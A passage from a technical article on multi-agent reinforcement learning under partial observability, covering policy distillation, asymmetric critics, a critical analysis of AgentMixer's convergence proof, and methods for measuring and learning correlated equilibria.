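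One remedy is Warrington and colleagues' algorithm, A2D, which alternates between training the student to copy the teacher and adjusting the teacher to raise the student's reward. In the pit game, a teacher trained this way would learn to take the detour. In both grid worlds, A2D reached the best reward possible without the full state, in about as many interactions as it takes to train a policy that sees the full state. AgentMixer instead keeps the most likely actions of the joint and local policies the same.

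In another simulated experiment, a car passes a parked truck, and in half the trials a child runs out from behind it. The teacher knows whether there is a child and drives at the speed limit if there is none. A distilled student also speeds up, and may see the child too late to stop. A2D learned more slowly than plain distillation but avoided the collisions.

### When the history reveals the state

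Cai and colleagues prove that distillation can fail even when observations are informative. Their example has one step, two states, two actions and two observations. The first action earns 1 in state 1, and the second earns a small reward $\epsilon$ in state 2. Every other state-action pair earns nothing. Observation 1 always appears in state 1, and appears in state 2 with probability $1-\gamma$. They choose the starting probabilities so that both states are equally likely after observation 1.

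The teacher takes the first action in state 1 and the second in state 2. After observation 1, the student therefore tosses a coin and earns $(1+\epsilon)/4$, although always taking the first action would earn 1/2. Imitation gives the two states equal weight, even though the choice matters much more in state 1. The game is $\gamma$-observable, and for every $\gamma$ below 1 the student loses at least

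$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\gamma)}{4}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the student earns about 0.22 instead of 0.37, an actual loss in return of 0.15. The result holds for a broad family of divergences and any method of collecting data, so neither changing the training loss nor gathering more episodes solves the problem.

Distillation works if the history removes all uncertainty about the state. Cai and colleagues call this the deterministic filter condition. The first observation must reveal the first state, and after that there must be a function $\psi_h$ such that

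$$s_h = \psi_h(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1}, o_h).$$

Under this condition, an agent that knows the previous state can work out the current one from its last action and the new observation. The condition holds if each observation can occur in only one state. It also holds if the starting state is fixed and actions have predictable effects, however poor the observations are. In either case, the average $\hat\pi$ is taken over a single state, so it equals the teacher's action.

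Cai and colleagues' algorithm trains the teacher and the decoder $\psi_h$ separately. It runs the teacher in the simulator and records which state follows each combination of previous state, action and observation. At each step, the student then applies the learned decoder and plays the teacher's action for the decoded state. If the chance of a decoding error during an episode is at most $\epsilon$, the student loses at most $H\epsilon$ compared with the teacher.

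For each step, this takes

$$\frac{AOS + \log(H/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $\delta$ is the probability that training fails. With ten states, four actions, four observations, ten steps, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the total is about 17 million episodes. The number stays polynomial even if the agent needs a long history to identify the state. Without access to the state in training, a learner may need about $A^k$ episodes when this takes $k$ steps, which is already a trillion for four actions and $k = 20$.

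### When to distil and when to learn directly

Real observations rarely identify the state with certainty. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) study a single agent whose observation reveals the state with probability $1-\delta$ and can be misleading otherwise. They compare distillation with reinforcement learning that never sees the state, giving both learned policies a memory of the last $L$ steps.

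Their theory makes the answer depend on whether actions have predictable effects. If they do, each new observation helps correct earlier mistakes. With total rewards between 0 and 1, a distilled student then loses at most

$$O(\delta) + 2H\sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{L/2}$$

compared with the teacher. For $\delta = 0.001$, 100 states and 100 steps, the second term is about 0.13 with a memory of four steps and 0.001 with six.

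If the environment is random, old observations may contain little information about the current state. If the environment draws a new state at every step, a longer memory doesn't help identify it at all. A student that misreads one observation in a hundred will then make at least one mistake in 63 per cent of 100-step episodes. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues use such an environment to show that the student's behaviour can stay far from the teacher's however long its memory is. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it only needs to find the action with the best average reward after each observation. Its guarantee improves with a longer memory whether or not the environment is random, but the computing time grows exponentially with the memory length $L$.

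Experiments with simulated walking bodies controlled from images were consistent with this. Without added noise, DAgger reached the best final reward in all three tasks, and reached it faster than reinforcement learning. When the researchers added random noise to the motors in the two harder tasks, reinforcement learning outperformed DAgger, generally by more as the noise increased. A longer memory sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help distillation.

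In an environment with a noise level of 0.2, students also did better with teachers trained with more noise than with a teacher trained at that level. Teachers trained with more noise tend to act alike in similar states, so a student loses less when it confuses two of these states. The advantage disappeared when the student's environment had no noise.

In a game, the random choices of other agents add more noise, which suggests that distillation would work less well there. However, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues studied only single agents and left out tasks that require gathering information.

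### Critics that see only the state

In asymmetric actor-critic, the trainer uses the full state without a teacher by giving it to the critic, while the policy acts on its own history. The policy learns from its own rewards and can discover actions that no teacher would show it, as long as the critic evaluates them correctly.

A critic that receives only the state may not credit the agent for gathering information. In a version of the pit game with no detour, the agent can first look for the pit, which reduces its reward by 0.1. It always survives if it has looked, and survives half the time otherwise. If the agent currently looks half the time, a critic that receives only the pit's position gives the same value, 0.75, whether or not the agent has looked.

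| | Critic sees only the state | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Look first | $0.75 - 0.1 = 0.65$ | $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$ |
| Do not look | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Looking is worth 0.4 more than not looking, but the critic estimates that it is worth 0.1 less, so training will teach the agent to stop looking. The state determines what the environment will do next, but not the agent's actions, which depend on what it has seen.

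In *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Baisero and Amato (2021) prove the general result that a critic that sees only the state can be biased. Two histories can imply the same probabilities for the state but lead the agent to act differently. Their values can then differ, but the critic must assign both the same expected value. In tasks without a fixed length, the value of a state may not be well defined, because it depends on how often the agent arrives there with each history. Cai and colleagues confirm that the bias also occurs in games with a fixed number of steps.

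Baisero and Amato's solution is a critic that sees both the history and the state. Averaged over the possible states, its values are correct:

$$V^\pi(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid \tau}\big[V^\pi(\tau, s)\big].$$

On eight navigation tasks that require memory or information gathering, the state-only critic was competitive in one and failed, settled on a worse policy or became unstable in the others. The critic with both inputs matched or beat the alternatives in all eight, and only it solved two tasks in which the agent must first ask which way leads to the goal, called "heaven".

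Baisero and Amato argue that the true state adds no information the policy update needs, since the correct value given the history already contains that information. In theory, a state drawn at random from the agent's belief would work equally well. They think the state helps because it summarises a long history in a form the critic can easily learn from.

*Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) takes a different approach to learning directly with the state. Its policies imitate past actions in proportion to how well they turned out, and training uses the state only to judge those outcomes. The paper shows that the usual step-by-step method of learning values fails if the value functions receive only the agent's limited summary of its history.

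Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) show in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, in teams, a state-only critic can bias each agent's policy update by an unlimited amount. A central critic that sees everyone's histories avoids this bias. However, it gives the same expected update as separate critics, with more variance, so it does not solve the coordination problems that separate learners face. In most of the common benchmarks they tried, the choice of critic made little difference, which they attribute partly to how little is hidden from the agents in those benchmarks.

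### Averaging values instead of actions

Cai and colleagues use a critic with both inputs in an algorithm for $\gamma$-observable problems, where distillation can fail. Under standard assumptions, these problems require more than polynomial computing time. The ordinary asymmetric actor-critic does only a small amount of computing per episode, so it also needs more than a polynomial number of episodes to solve them.

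Their version does more computing between episodes. It first learns an approximate belief $b(s \mid z)$ about the state given the last $L$ steps, $z$, and then updates the policy for every possible $z$ at once:

$$\pi^{t}(a \mid z) \propto \pi^{t-1}(a \mid z)\, \exp\Big(\eta \sum_s b(s \mid z)\, Q^{t-1}(z, s, a)\Big).$$

Here $Q^{t-1}$ is the critic's estimate for the current policy and $\eta$ is the step size. Unlike distillation, which averages the teacher's actions, this rule averages the values of the student's own options. In the original pit game, left and right each have an average value of 0.5 and the detour has 0.8. Starting from equal probabilities with $\eta = 1$, the policy takes the detour more than 99 per cent of the time after 20 updates.

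To learn the belief, the algorithm explores with policies that see the state, covering every state they can reach reasonably often. It leaves out states that are almost impossible to reach, because poor estimates of them could make the learned model much less observable than the real one. The number of episodes is then polynomial, but computing time is still quasi-polynomial.

### Learning equilibria with access to the state

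Both approaches extend to games with several self-interested agents, where they can target a correlated equilibrium. Cai and colleagues use Liu and Zhang's definition of that equilibrium. The agents again share part of their history when they act, and their policies can use a shared seed.

The teacher is an equilibrium of the game in which every agent sees the state. Distillation requires each agent to be able to work out the current state on its own, from the common information and its private information. It is not enough for the agents' combined observations to identify the state, as the earlier game with a dummy agent shows. When every agent can work out the state, they can all use the seed to draw the teacher's joint action for that state, which preserves the correlation. Under this condition, the game is in effect fully observed for an agent that remembers and interprets its history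 correctly.

The decoders also have to work when an agent deviates. Suppose they are accurate whenever everyone follows the teacher, but an agent can steer the game into an unfamiliar state that the others mistake for one in which they should give way. The deviation might then pay, although it would not have paid against the teacher. The algorithm therefore explores each agent's possible deviations while the others keep following the teacher. If the teacher has a gap of at most $\epsilon/2$ and each decoder errs with probability at most

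$$\frac{\epsilon}{4nH^2}$$

at every step under every such deviation, the distilled policy is an $\epsilon$-approximate Nash or coarse correlated equilibrium. A separate version of the algorithm handles correlated equilibria, where a deviation may also depend on the recommended action.

When agents cannot identify the state individually, Cai and colleagues combine the common-information method with a learned belief over both the state and the agents' private information. At each truncated piece of common information, the algorithm solves a one-shot game whose payoffs are optimistic values weighted by this belief. It also keeps pessimistic estimates and returns the policy whose optimistic and pessimistic values are closest. The equilibrium gap is at most $\epsilon + H^2\epsilon_b$, where $\epsilon_b$ is the error in the belief.

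| Method | What the observations must reveal | Equilibria | Episodes | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation with decoders | The state, to each agent separately | Nash, CE and CCE, given a teacher of that kind | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Belief-weighted values | Enough for $\gamma$-observability, taken together | Nash in two-player zero-sum games, otherwise CE and CCE | Polynomial | Quasi-polynomial |
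| Liu and Zhang, without the state | Enough for $\gamma$-observability, taken together | Nash in cooperative and two-player zero-sum games, otherwise CE and CCE | Quasi-polynomial | Quasi-polynomial |

The guarantees in the first two rows also require that beliefs not depend on the agents' past strategies, which holds under the sharing patterns described earlier. The first row excludes the work of finding the teacher, which can be hard if the teacher has to be a Nash equilibrium.

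Once it has a sufficiently accurate belief, the second method needs about

$$\frac{H^4 SAO \log(SAHO/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes. For the earlier game with ten states, ten steps, four joint actions and four joint observations, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 1.7 billion if we set the constant to 1. Learning the belief adds a further polynomial number. Liu and Zhang's bound for the same game, with $\gamma = 0.5$, was about $10^{173}$. $A$ and $O$ still grow exponentially with the number of agents, but the bound no longer raises them to a large power.

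Access to the state does much less to reduce computing time. The method, like Liu and Zhang's, needs a window of past steps whose length grows with $\gamma^{-4}$. In this example the window is about 110 steps, far longer than the game, so truncation doesn't shorten any history and the algorithm has to handle all of them in full.

Cai and colleagues ran their experiments on randomly generated single-agent problems with at most three states and ten steps. Distillation earned the highest average reward in all eight cases where the history revealed the state, but its lead was often smaller than the variation between runs. They did not test the multi-agent algorithms or measure equilibrium gaps.

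## AgentMixer and its proof of convergence

Distillation trains the central policy first, so it may come to rely on information and correlation that the local policies cannot reproduce when they copy it. AgentMixer trains the central and local policies together. Li and colleagues published it at the AAAI conference in April 2025, with a proof that it converges to an $\epsilon$-approximate correlated equilibrium. The algorithms described so far that have similar guarantees are far too slow for large games or need strong assumptions, so a guarantee for a neural method that runs on ordinary benchmarks would be a real advance.

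### The mixing network

AgentMixer is for teams with a shared reward. Each agent has a local policy network that maps the agent's local history to a distribution over actions. During training, another network, the Policy Modifier, receives the full state and the parameters of every agent's action distribution. These parameters are means and standard deviations when actions are continuous, and scores that determine each action's probability when actions are discrete.

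The Policy Modifier arranges its inputs in a table $X$ with one row per agent and one column per feature, and processes the table in two stages:

$$Y = X + W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\mathrm{LN}(X)\big), \qquad Z = Y + \sigma\big(\mathrm{LN}(Y)\,U_1\big)\,U_2.$$

Here $\mathrm{LN}$ rescales the entries, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $W$ and $U$ are learned weight matrices. Multiplying from the left combines entries in the same column, which mixes information across agents. Multiplying from the right combines entries in the same row, which processes each agent's features separately. The output $Z$ adjusts the local policies to form a joint policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$.

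The joint policy acts in the simulator, and a standard single-agent method trains it as if one agent chose all the actions. Li and colleagues mainly use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. With their settings, PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than 20 per cent in one update. Because the joint policy is built from the local ones, each update also changes the local networks.

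After training, the algorithm returns only the local policies. The agents act without the Policy Modifier, the critic, the full state or a shared random seed, so they follow a product policy.

### The consistency rule

To keep the joint policy from relying on information that the agents will lack, Li and colleagues require it to have the same mode, or most likely action, as the local policies:

$$\mathrm{Mode}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big) = \Big(\mathrm{Mode}\big(\pi_1(\cdot \mid \tau_1)\big), \dots, \mathrm{Mode}\big(\pi_n(\cdot \mid \tau_n)\big)\Big).$$

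They call this Individual-Global-Consistency. The full state may influence how the agents explore around their most likely actions, but not which actions those are.

For continuous actions, the joint policy is a Gaussian distribution:

$$\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s) = \mathcal{N}\Big(\big(\mu_1(\tau_1), \dots, \mu_n(\tau_n)\big),\; \sigma_\theta^2(s)\Big).$$

The means come from the local policies and the standard deviations from the Policy Modifier. The mode of a Gaussian is its mean, so the rule always holds. But Li and colleagues specify no covariance between agents, so the agents' deviations from their means are independent given the state and the local histories. The Policy Modifier can make two agents explore widely in the same states, but not in the same direction. If the two robots carrying a table both aim straight at the pillar, they will swerve to the same side only half the time,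 whatever the standard deviations.

The discrete version adapts a standard way of drawing a random action. Let $\alpha_k$ be the probability that an agent's local policy gives to action $k$. Draw a number $u_k$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each action, compute $g_k = -\log(-\log u_k)$, and choose the action with the highest $g_k + \log \alpha_k$. Each action then comes up with exactly its probability $\alpha_k$. In AgentMixer, the network produces the numbers $u_k$, and the agent's part of the joint policy is

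$$\pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big((g_k + \log \alpha_k)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((g_j + \log \alpha_j)/\lambda\big)},$$

where the temperature $\lambda$ controls how random the choice is.

This formula does not guarantee the consistency rule. Suppose the local policy chooses A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the network outputs 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. At $\lambda = 1$, the joint policy chooses B 69 per cent of the time, so the mode changes from A to B. Li and colleagues write that the joint policy reduces to the local policies as the temperature approaches 0. That is true if the $u_k$ are independent uniform draws, but with these outputs the joint policy's probability of choosing B would approach 1. To preserve the mode, training would also have to limit how much the noise can favour one action over another, and the formula contains no such limit.

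### Training under the rule

If the joint policy obeys the rule, it can avoid the failure of distillation in the pit game, where the safe side of the path earns 1, the pit 0 and the detour 0.8. If its mode is "left", the joint policy earns 1 when the pit is on the right. When the pit is on the left, "left" must still be its most likely action, so the best it can do is choose all three actions about equally often, which earns 0.6. Its average is therefore at most 0.8. If its mode is the detour, it can take the detour slightly more than half the time and pass on the safe side otherwise, which earns almost 0.9. Training therefore favours the detour, which is also the best action for an agent that cannot see the pit.

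This does not always work, because training maximizes the reward of the joint policy, not that of the local policies. Suppose a single agent has five actions and cannot tell two equally likely states apart.

| Action | Reward in state 1 | Reward in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C, D or E | 1 | −10 |

On its own, the agent should choose B, which earns 0.6 on average, while A earns 0.5. But a joint policy with A as its mode can earn almost 0.875. In state 1 it chooses A, C, D and E about equally often, for an average of 0.75, and in state 2 it always chooses A. A joint policy with B as its mode can earn only about 0.85. Training would therefore produce a joint policy with A as its mode, and the agent would earn 0.5 when it acts alone.

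The mismatch disappears if the joint policy stops randomising. It then always plays its mode, which deterministic local policies also play, so both earn the same return.

### The proof

Theorem 2 of Li and colleagues states that the product policy generated by AgentMixer is an $\epsilon$-approximate correlated equilibrium. The proof first treats training the joint policy as a single-agent problem. A theorem about trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an earlier method related to PPO, then implies that the joint policy's value never falls between updates. The Bolzano-Weierstrass theorem implies that the sequence of policies has a limit point $\pi_{\theta^*}$, meaning that some subsequence converges to it.

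Let $\bar\pi$ be the best joint policy, and define $\epsilon$ as the limit point's shortfall:

$$\epsilon = V^{\bar\pi}(s) - V^{\pi_{\theta^*}}(s).$$

No joint policy can then beat $\pi_{\theta^*}$ by more than $\epsilon$. Write $\pi_\phi$ for the product of the local policies and $f$ for the changes that the Policy Modifier makes to them, so that $\pi_{\theta^*} = f_{\theta^*} \diamond \pi_\phi$. It follows that

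$$V^{f_{\theta^*} \diamond \pi_\phi}(s) + \epsilon \ge \max_f V^{f \diamond \pi_\phi}(s).$$

Li and colleagues then use the consistency rule to set $f_{\theta^*} \diamond \pi_\phi = \pi_\phi$, which gives

$$V^{\pi_\phi}(s) \ge \max_f V^{f \diamond \pi_\phi}(s) - \epsilon.$$

They identify this inequality with the definition of an $\epsilon$-approximate correlated equilibrium.

### Steady improvement

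The theorem on which the proof relies comes from Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. It limits how much harm a single update can do. Let $L_\pi(\pi')$ be the value we would predict for a new policy $\pi'$ if it visited the same states as the old policy $\pi$. Then

$$V^{\pi'} \ge L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{4\beta A_{\max}}{(1-\beta)^2}\,\alpha^2,$$

where $\beta$ is the discount factor, $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action, and $\alpha$ is the most probability that the update moves between actions in any state. If the algorithm always picks the policy that maximises the right side, the value cannot fall, because keeping the old policy is one of the options.

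This argument needs exact advantages in every state and an exact solution to the maximisation. It also allows only tiny updates. The predicted gain is at most $2\alpha A_{\max}/(1-\beta)$, so it can outweigh the penalty only if

$$\alpha \le \frac{1-\beta}{2\beta}.$$

With AgentMixer's discount factor of 0.99, this is about half a percentage point of probability per update.

Practical TRPO takes larger steps by replacing the penalty with a limit on the average change across states. PPO is a further approximation that clips the objective and uses only first derivatives, as Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Schulman and colleagues found that TRPO tends to improve steadily in experiments despite its approximations, so it is reasonable to expect steady improvement from AgentMixer. But the theorem does not guarantee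 it for the algorithm that Li and colleagues ran.

Even a guarantee that the value never falls would not prove that a limit point is an equilibrium. A method that never changes its policy meets that guarantee, and its limit point is the policy it started with, which may not be an equilibrium. The proof must also show that training cannot stop while some agent could still gain by deviating.

Kuba and colleagues do this for an idealised method in cooperative games where every agent sees the state. The agents update one at a time in random order, and each has a fixed positive chance of going first. If an agent could still improve at a limit point, it would do so whenever it went first, but the values have already converged. Every limit point is therefore a Nash equilibrium. AgentMixer's proof has no comparable argument and instead includes any remaining shortfall in $\epsilon$.

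### How large epsilon can be

Li and colleagues give no upper bound on $\epsilon$, so the theorem applies to any policy, trained or not. The climbing game, one of their test cases, illustrates this. One agent chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and both receive the reward shown.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| **Centre** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 11 | −30 | 0 |

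Agents that choose at random earn about −3.4 on average, which is 14.4 less than the best outcome. Random play is therefore an $\epsilon$-approximate correlated equilibrium with $\epsilon = 14.4$. With the guarantee of Liu and colleagues, the user instead chooses $\epsilon$ in advance and gets a number of episodes sufficient to reach it.

The shortfall can also be much larger than the equilibrium gap. In the climbing game, (Centre, Middle) earns 7, which is 4 short of the best outcome, but its equilibrium gap is zero because neither agent can gain by switching alone. A correlated equilibrium only rules out gains from changes by one agent at a time, whereas the proof compares the policy with everything the agents could achieve by changing together.

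Under partial observation, the shortfall also includes the value of the hidden information. The joint policies in the proof can depend on the full state, so the best one earns 1 in the hidden-bit game, while agents that cannot see the bit earn at most 1/2. If the joint policy equals the product policy, as the last step of the proof requires, then $\epsilon$ is at least 1/2 for every outcome of training. This includes the policy in which both agents always name 0, which is an exact equilibrium and the best the team can do.

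Even if we compare the policy only with joint policies that obey the consistency rule, the best product policy in the hidden-bit game still has a shortfall $\epsilon$ of about 1/4. A joint policy whose mode is "both name 0" obeys the rule, but it can still name 1 almost half the time when the bit is 1, and so earn almost 3/4.

The restricted comparison also excludes the most important deviations, those that change an agent's most likely action. An agent that always picks an action worth 0 could gain 1 by switching to an action worth 1. A modification that keeps the original action most likely can switch only about half the time, so it gains at most about 1/2, and $\epsilon$ no longer bounds the equilibrium gap.

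The argument also depends on the shared reward. In Chicken, the total payoff is highest when both drivers swerve. The shortfall in total payoff is then zero, but either driver can still gain 1 by daring. The proof therefore does not extend to agents with conflicting interests, where correlated equilibrium is most useful.

### Equal modes and equal policies

The last step of the proof replaces the joint policy with the product policy because their modes agree, but two policies with the same mode can behave very differently. Suppose the robots carrying a table go left together with probability 0.6 and right together with probability 0.4, so they always succeed. The mode is "both left". If each robot's local policy goes left with probability 0.6, the modes agree and the rule holds. But the robots choose independently, so they pass on the same side with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$.

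With many agents, the mode is even less representative of what the team usually does. If ten agents act independently and each chooses its most likely action with probability 0.6, all ten do so together only 0.6 per cent of the time.

If both policies are deterministic, equal modes do make them equal, and the step is valid. It is nearly valid if they are close to deterministic. Suppose that at every step, each policy chooses the common mode with probability at least $1-\delta$. If we run the two policies side by side for $H$ steps, they take the same actions throughout except with probability at most $2\delta H$. For total rewards between 0 and $R$, the product policy's equilibrium gap is then at most

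$$\epsilon + 2\delta H R.$$

With $\delta = 0.001$ and 100 steps, the extra term is a fifth of the largest possible reward. Repairing the theorem would require adding this term or proving that training removes the randomness. Li and colleagues do not prove that it does, and in their discrete tasks they add a small bonus for random behaviour, which works against removing it.

### Why the result can only be a Nash equilibrium

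Even with these repairs, the agents would not end up with the correlation that distinguishes a correlated equilibrium from a Nash equilibrium. If modifications can depend on the local history, a product policy that is a correlated equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. This is because the modification $\phi_i(\tau_i, a_i) = \pi_i'(\tau_i)$ ignores the recommended action and can switch agent $i$ to any deterministic policy $\pi_i'$, and a randomised policy can do no better than the best deterministic one. By the same argument, a product policy that is an $\epsilon$-approximate correlated equilibrium is also an $\epsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium.

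The weaker definition that Li and colleagues use avoids this conclusion only because its modifications cannot depend on the history.

Li and colleagues describe AgentMixer's Policy Modifier as an observer who makes recommendations, and the consistency rule as an obligation to follow them. In a correlated equilibrium, however, agents follow recommendations out of self-interest. AgentMixer also uses the Policy Modifier only during training, so any correlation it provides is absent when the agents later act on their own.

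A shared random seed cannot raise the best reward attainable by a team with unlimited memory, so in principle such a team loses nothing by acting without one. The value of correlation during training therefore depends on whether it helps the agents find a policy with high reward.

### Exploring together

The climbing game shows why it might. If both agents start by choosing at random, Top looks best to the row agent, with an average reward of 3.7, and Right looks best to the column agent, with 1.7. They move to (Top, Right), which earns 5. The column agent then switches to Middle for 6, and the row agent to Centre for 7. They stay there because Bottom becomes the row agent's best choice only if the column agent plays Left instead of Middle more than 77 per cent of the time. Against Centre, each move to Left lowers the team's reward by 37. A central policy can try Bottom and Left together,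 receive 11, and make that pair more likely without making the pairs that earn −30 more likely.

This is the strongest case for AgentMixer. It learned the best outcome in Li and colleagues' experiment, as did a method that stays centralised when the agents act, while most of the other methods reached worse outcomes. However, the game has no hidden state, and the formula for discrete actions gives each agent a separate distribution. Unless the network receives random input, which Li and colleagues do not specify, the agents explore independently in this game. If they do, the result could come from some other effect of the Policy Modifier on training.

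Wang, Ye and Lu (2022), in *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution*, describe a method in which the correlation is explicit. During training, each agent sees the actions of the agents before it:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

Each of these policies consists of an independent policy plus a learned correction for the other agents' actions, and the agents drop the correction when they act. In one example, two agents steer a point towards any of four goals, and the point moves only if both choose the same direction. Under the earlier method that Wang and colleagues build on, which keeps the agents independent during training, the agents struggled to learn anything useful. When their policies were correlated during training, they learned to reach the different goals.

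Wang and colleagues also prove that every correlated policy has an independent counterpart with the same value in every state. For example, if a policy picks (A, A) or (B, B) with equal probability and both are equally good, the agents can always pick (A, A) instead. In general, independent choices can achieve any average value between those of the worst and best joint actions, so at each state some independent choice matches the correlated policy's value.

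This argument assumes that every agent sees the state. In the hidden-bit game, a policy that sees the bit earns 1 and has no equivalent among policies that don't see it. In practice, Wang and colleagues replace the state with local histories, but their theorem does not cover that case. AgentMixer addresses it directly, but its proof is weakest there.

### Later methods

No one appears to have published a reply or correction to AgentMixer's proof. Later papers on related methods prove more limited results.

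Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization*, prove a guarantee about the policies that the agents will use. Their method, MAGPO, uses a central guide $\mu$, whose agents choose in sequence and see one another's choices, and keeps it close to a product policy $\pi$. They show why this is necessary with an example in which three agents must name numbers that add up to 10. A central policy can have the first agent name 3 or 4 at random, the second name 3, and the third complete the sum. Agents that copy this policy independently succeed only half the time.

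In each round, the guide collects data and improves its policy. The product policy then moves as close to the guide as it can, and the guide restarts from the product policy. If every agent sees the state and the algorithm has exact values, the product policy's value never falls. The improved guide satisfies

$$\hat\mu(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(\eta\, Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is the value of taking the joint action $a$ and then following $\pi_k$. Minimising the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\mu)$ over product policies is the same as maximising

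$$\eta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi_k}(s,a) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_k(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

at every state. Keeping $\pi_k$ is an option, so the new policy's expected value is at least as high.

The divergence also takes its arguments in the opposite order from the one used in distillation, and this reversed order discourages averaging. If the guide always sends the two robots the same way, sometimes left and sometimes right, any product policy that sometimes separates them has an infinite divergence, so the robots must settle on one side.

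With hidden states, the agents must use one policy for all the states they cannot tell apart, so they cannot improve at each state separately and the proof no longer applies. The practical version of MAGPO instead discourages the guide from making any action much more or less likely than the local policies do. This is stricter than AgentMixer's requirement of equal modes, because it applies to every action's probability. The theorem does not cover equilibria, and policies whose value never falls can still stop improving before they reach one.

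Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Correlated Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Subteams*, divide a large team into groups whose members coordinate fully with one another but only loosely with other groups. They prove that a regularised policy gradient method converges to near-optimal policies if the problem decomposes in a suitable way. In their joint policies, some agents' actions depend directly on the actions of others. If the agents keep this dependence when they act, they need to communicate within their groups, whereas AgentMixer's agents do not need to communicate.

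## Experiments that measure incentives to deviate

The proof for AgentMixer does not bound how much an agent could gain by deviating, so only an experiment can show the size of the equilibrium gap. The basic procedure is to freeze the trained policies, let one agent try to increase its own return while the others keep following theirs, and repeat this for every agent. Because the other agents' policies are fixed, the deviating agent faces a single-agent problem with hidden state.

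### Three ways to estimate the gap

In a small game, a program can go through every possible history and compute the best deviation exactly. In a larger game, researchers can use reinforcement learning to train a new policy for the deviating agent. Suppose this policy earns $\hat V_i$, and the best possible deviation would earn at most $\epsilon_{BR}$ more. The agent's true gain $g_i$ then satisfies

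$$\hat V_i - V_i^{\pi} \;\le\; g_i \;\le\; \hat V_i - V_i^{\pi} + \epsilon_{BR}.$$

The experiment measures only the left side, and $\epsilon_{BR}$ is usually unknown, so a weak search understates the gap. Suppose a deviation increases the agent's return only if it makes ten particular choices in a row, each between two actions. Random exploration finds this sequence once in 1,024 episodes on average, so about 91 per cent of searches that last 100 episodes will miss it and give a measured gap of zero. A failed search therefore cannot prove that a policy is an equilibrium, though finding a profitable deviation can prove that it is not.

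The third method uses a neural network to predict what an agent would gain from each alternative action. This takes little compute because it needs no search, but the prediction can be too high or too low. If training also rewards policies for low predicted gains, it will favour policies whose gains the network underestimates.

The result also depends on what the deviating agent can see. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the mediator as a random seed broadcast to both policies. In a game with the same payoffs as Chicken, this raises the total payoff from 9.33 at the best Nash equilibrium to 10.5, but only if each agent sees just its own recommendation. A deviator tested under that condition gains nothing. If the test shows it the whole seed, it gains 1/2 on average, because half the time the recommendation is for both drivers to swerve, and a driver who goes straight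 instead gains 1.

### Correlated-Q learning

Correlated-Q learning dates from 2003 and was an early attempt to learn correlated equilibria in games with several steps. It stores a value $Q_i(s,a)$ for every agent, state and joint action. After the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$ and reach $s'$, it updates

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r_i + \beta \sum_{a'} \sigma_{s'}(a')\,Q_i(s',a')\Big],$$

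where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\beta$ the discount factor and $\sigma_{s'}$ a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game with payoffs $Q(s', \cdot)$. A linear program finds this equilibrium.

Since a game can have many correlated equilibria, the method needs a rule for choosing one. Its four variants maximise the sum of the agents' payoffs, the lowest payoff, the highest payoff, or each agent's own payoff. In Chicken, maximising the sum or the lowest payoff gives each driver 5.25, while maximising the highest payoff gives 7 to one driver and 2 to the other. Under the last rule, each agent plays its part in the equilibrium that gives it the highest payoff, so both drivers dare and crash.

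In *Correlated Q-Learning*, Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005) report that correlated Q-learning learned correlated equilibrium policies on a standard set of test games. They also prove that certain variants converge in zero-sum games and in games where all agents share a reward. The method's linear program computes the gain from disobeying a recommendation exactly, but it uses learned values, so the true gain can be positive until those values are correct. The method also requires every agent to see the state. Like backward induction, it targets equilibria in which agents receive recommendations one step at a time, so these equilibria may fail if agents see their whole policies in advance.

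### Growing a pool of policies

Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, made the search for deviations part of training. Their method, Joint Policy-Space Response Oracles (JPSRO), keeps a pool of policies for each agent and repeats four steps:

1. Compute what every combination of policies in the pools earns for each agent. This gives a one-shot game whose actions are policies.
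2. Find a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium $\sigma$ of that game.
3. For each agent, find the best policy in the full game against the others' part of $\sigma$.
4. Add the new policies to the pools, and stop if none of them gains anything.

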